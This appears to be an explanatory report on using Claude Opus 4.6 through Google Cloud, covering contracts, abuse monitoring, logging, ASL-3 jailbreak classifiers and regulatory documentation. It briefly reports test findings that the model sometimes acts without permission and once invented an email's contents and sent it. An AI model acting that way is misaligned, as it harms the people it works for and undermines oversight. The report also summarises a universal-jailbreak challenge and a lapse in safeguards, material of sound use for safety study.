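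Google therefore has more reason to include at least a few results where it makes claims about performance. For example, next to "highly accurate", it could give the 72.7% score and warn that the model sometimes acts without permission even when told not to. A dated link to the system card would address the risk of outdated numbers. Anthropic's own launch post similarly summarizes the main safety findings in a few sentences and directs readers to the system card for details.

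## Terms, logging and misuse monitoring for Claude on Google Cloud

A company that uses Opus 4.6 through Google has obligations to two suppliers. Google runs the service, bills for it and checks for abuse. Anthropic decides what customers may do with the model, but under its published terms it has no access to their prompts or the model's replies.

### The contract

Google Cloud states on its abuse-monitoring page that Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service, or another agreement between the customer and Anthropic, govern the use of Anthropic's models. The customer has a separate agreement with Google for the cloud service. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which supplement the Commercial Terms, allow customers to use Claude on a cloud platform only if they also comply with the platform owner's policies.

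Each use must therefore comply with both companies' policies. Anthropic's Usage Policy lists prohibited uses and sets requirements for high-risk ones, while Google has an Acceptable Use Policy and a Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy. Anthropic regularly updates its policy in response to how people use its models, so the version a customer first read may be out of date.

Under the supplementary terms, Anthropic takes no responsibility for Google's platform, even if a change to it disrupts a customer's use of Claude. Customers pay Google at Anthropic's current rates. New rates take effect 30 days after either company posts them, or sooner if the customer receives notice.

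Customers of Vertex AI used to have their own contract with Anthropic. Under the *Anthropic on Vertex* terms of 19 March 2024 (Anthropic, 2024), Anthropic received data on how much each customer used the service, but not the prompts or replies. It could ask customers to verify their identity and explain their use, and could require Google to suspend anyone who broke its acceptable use policy. Customers had to warn their users to check the model's factual claims before relying on them.

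Google now refers customers to the general Commercial Terms. An older version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* covered both Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's equivalent service, but neither version has a date, so it is unclear when the change happened. Customers should check the current Commercial Terms before assuming that any right or duty from 2024 still applies.

### How Google checks for misuse

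Google Cloud describes its ordinary abuse monitoring as follows:

1. Automated classifiers look for signs that a customer is breaking Google's policies.
2. If they detect suspicious activity that needs investigation, Google may log the customer's prompts. It keeps them for up to 90 days in the region the customer selected and doesn't train models on them. Customers who manage their own encryption keys can't use them to protect these logs.
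3. Authorised Google employees may read the flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain.
4. If the customer doesn't fix the problem, or the abuse is severe or repeated, Google may suspend or end access to Agent Platform or to Google Cloud services.

A company that runs its other systems on Google Cloud could therefore lose access to those systems as well as to Claude. Google logs prompts in this way only for customers on its standard online terms. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default.

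It is less certain that this process covers Opus 4.6, though it probably does. In August 2026, Google Cloud described the process without limiting it to particular models. By 23 November, the description was under a heading that begins "Google models not designated as", and Claude isn't a Google model. But Google also states on the November page that it uses the monitoring described there to make sure customers follow Anthropic's terms. Google may have added the heading only to separate this process from a new one for its own "Frontier Models". A customer who needs certainty can ask Google to confirm the coverage in writing.

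In July 2025, Google Cloud kept flagged prompts for up to 30 days, compared with 90 now. In August 2026, Google still offered a form for requesting an exemption from prompt logging, but the November description of ordinary monitoring doesn't mention one.

The process can also miss violations of Anthropic's Usage Policy. Google says it reads flagged prompts to find violations of its own policies, and some violations of Anthropic's would not show up in a prompt. For instance, if a professional has to review the model's advice before it reaches a client, Google can't tell from the prompt whether anyone did.

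### Whether the "Advanced AI" rules apply

Google monitors some models more closely, under the label "Advanced AI". The Anthropic models on its list are all versions of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, plus two groups that count only when customers use them within Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, a scheme for vetted security work. Those groups are Opus 4.7 and later, and Sonnet 5 and later. The page doesn't mention Opus 4.6. Google introduces the list with "including", so it may be incomplete, but Opus 4.6 is almost certainly outside the category because the Opus entry starts at version 4.7.

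| | Ordinary monitoring | "Advanced AI" monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What Google logs | Prompts, after a classifier flags suspicious activity | All prompts and responses |
| Maximum storage | 90 days | 30 days in the documentation, 60 in the contract |
| Who runs the automated checks | Google | Google and the model's developer |
| Exemptions | Automatic for customers with a Master Agreement | For some models, if the developer approves |
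| Position of Opus 4.6 | Probably covered | Not listed |

The 30-day storage limit in the right-hand column comes from the documentation page. The 60-day limit comes from Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, last changed on 27 May 2026, which also allows human review where necessary. Customers must accept the addendum before using an Advanced AI model, and it overrides the rest of their agreement with Google where the two conflict. Anyone planning around 30 days should therefore allow for 60.

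Google states a 30-day limit in a separate note on data retention, but that note names only Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If ordinary monitoring applies to Opus 4.6, Google may keep flagged prompts for up to 90 days.

Customers accept the addendum separately for each Google Cloud project. Its rules cover only the Advanced AI models in that project, so using Fable 5 alongside Opus 4.6 doesn't bring Opus 4.6 under them. Google could designate Opus 4.6 as Advanced AI later. In the addendum, Google promises 30 days' notice before doing this to a generally available feature, but customers who use only Opus 4.6 have had no reason to accept those terms.

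### Who can see prompts and replies

On its page about partner models, Google Cloud promises not to share customers' prompts or the models' responses with third parties. Anthropic states that the technology it supplies gives it no access to customers' Vertex AI instances, including their inputs and outputs. The two statements agree for Opus 4.6, but Google employees may still read flagged prompts.

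Google's promise is too broad for some other Claude models. To use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, customers must agree to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic's terms let it keep and review the inputs and outputs of "Covered Models", but don't list which models these are. Google's page connects the category with Advanced AI, which suggests that Opus 4.6 isn't included, but Anthropic has reserved the right to decide which models are.

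Customers can also keep their own records with Agent Platform's request-response logging service. Anthropic recommends a rolling log of at least 30 days so that customers can see how people use the model and investigate misuse. Turning on the service does not give Google or Anthropic access to the content.

According to an unofficial copy of Google Cloud's logging page, the logging service supports Claude and saves samples of requests and responses to a table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Google can also share logs for certain Advanced AI models with their developers, so the assurance about access may not cover every Claude model.

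For Opus 4.6, the customer's own log may be the only useful record when something goes wrong. In Anthropic's tests, the model sometimes invented the contents of an email and sent it. Google's classifiers would probably not flag such a message as abuse, so Google would have no reason to log anything. The customer could use its own log to find out what the model wrote and who received it, provided the log captures every request and not just a sample. But the log will also contain any confidential material employees put in their prompts, so the customer has to protect it accordingly.

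### ASL-3 safeguards on other companies' clouds

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) identifies Opus 4.6 as its most capable model under ASL-3 protections at the time. The main deployment safeguard is a set of real-time classifiers, separate language models that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow range of dangerous information. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable requests. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), written for the release of Claude Opus 4.

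The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards across many questions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight, and they needed an estimated 50 hours on average. Anthropic cautions that it ran the challenge on earlier classifiers and that the smaller ones it deployed might be less robust.

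For customers of Google, the question is whether these safeguards also run on Google's service. Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic has to document how a model meets the requirements even when a partner hosts it. Anthropic gives this account of other companies' environments:

- The real-time classifiers are consistent across environments, and so are the rules for exempting trusted users.
- Rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and the search for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets, don't depend on where the model runs.
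- Offline monitoring, which looks for harmful conversations afterwards, and rapid fixes for new jailbreaks exist in all environments, with "some technical implementation differences".
- Partners must protect the model's parameters with security controls equivalent to Anthropic's own, including multi-factor authentication, audit logs and penetration tests.

On this account, a request to Opus 4.6 for help with a biological weapon should pass through the same classifiers whether it is made through Google or Anthropic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, also states that the company's generally released models ship with classifiers, though this statement is not specific to Google Cloud.

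Outsiders can't check the claim because Anthropic keeps its documentation on third-party environments internal for confidentiality reasons. Anthropic says it tests whether safeguards perform consistently across its products, but it doesn't publish results for each cloud.

Offline monitoring is the hardest part to reconcile with the privacy terms because it requires access to conversations. Anthropic has no access to Opus 4.6 customers' content on Google Cloud, and Google ordinarily logs prompts only after a flag. The monitoring software might run inside Google's systems without exposing any text to Anthropic, but Anthropic doesn't explain the arrangement in its public reports.

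The clearest statement about cloud deployments comes from a forum discussion about model theft. Habryka questioned whether Anthropic could meet its ASL-3 security commitments if executives at Google, Microsoft or Amazon were able to extract its models from their data centres. Someone replying on Anthropic's behalf said that ASL-3 protections extend to all its deployment environments and that "cloud environments are no different". Habryka concluded that Anthropic probably counts cloud companies' executives as "sophisticated insiders", a group its security standard excludes, and called it an extreme stretch to treat nearly everyone at those companies as an insider. Neither side was discussing whether the classifiers run on customers' requests, so the reply is only weak evidence on that point.

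The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms. Roughly 50,000 people had access. The lapse lasted eleven months, including the launch of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic was responsible for the safeguards on those platforms. The people with access were not Google's customers, and the lapse doesn't show a similar gap on Google Cloud, but it is a reason not to rely on general assurances. Results from tests on Google's service would be much more convincing.

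Some of Anthropic's other protections may not apply on Google Cloud. Anthropic scans uploads to its "first-party services" for child sexual abuse material, and it reported 5,005 pieces of content to the US clearing house for such reports in the second half of 2025. A business that lets the public upload images to Opus 4.6 through Google shouldn't assume that this scanning covers those images.

### What the law requires Anthropic to document

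Under Article 53(1)(b) of the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must provide companies that build the model into their own AI systems with up-to-date documentation that gives them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and information about the training data.

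Google's documentation page for Opus 4.6 covers the release date and formats, but not the architecture, parameter count or training data. On its own, it would meet only part of Annex XII of the EU AI Act. Anthropic may still be complying with the law, because it can supply the rest elsewhere. It has to give the documentation to companies that build on its model, but it doesn't have to publish all of it.

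California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported. The law requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic responded with its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. The framework describes the company's procedures for all its frontier models, so a catalogue entry for one model could hardly replace it.

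SB 53 also requires the developer to publish a transparency report on its own website for each new frontier model. The developer may include it in a larger document, such as a system card or model card. Here "model card" means Anthropic's own document, not Google's catalogue card.
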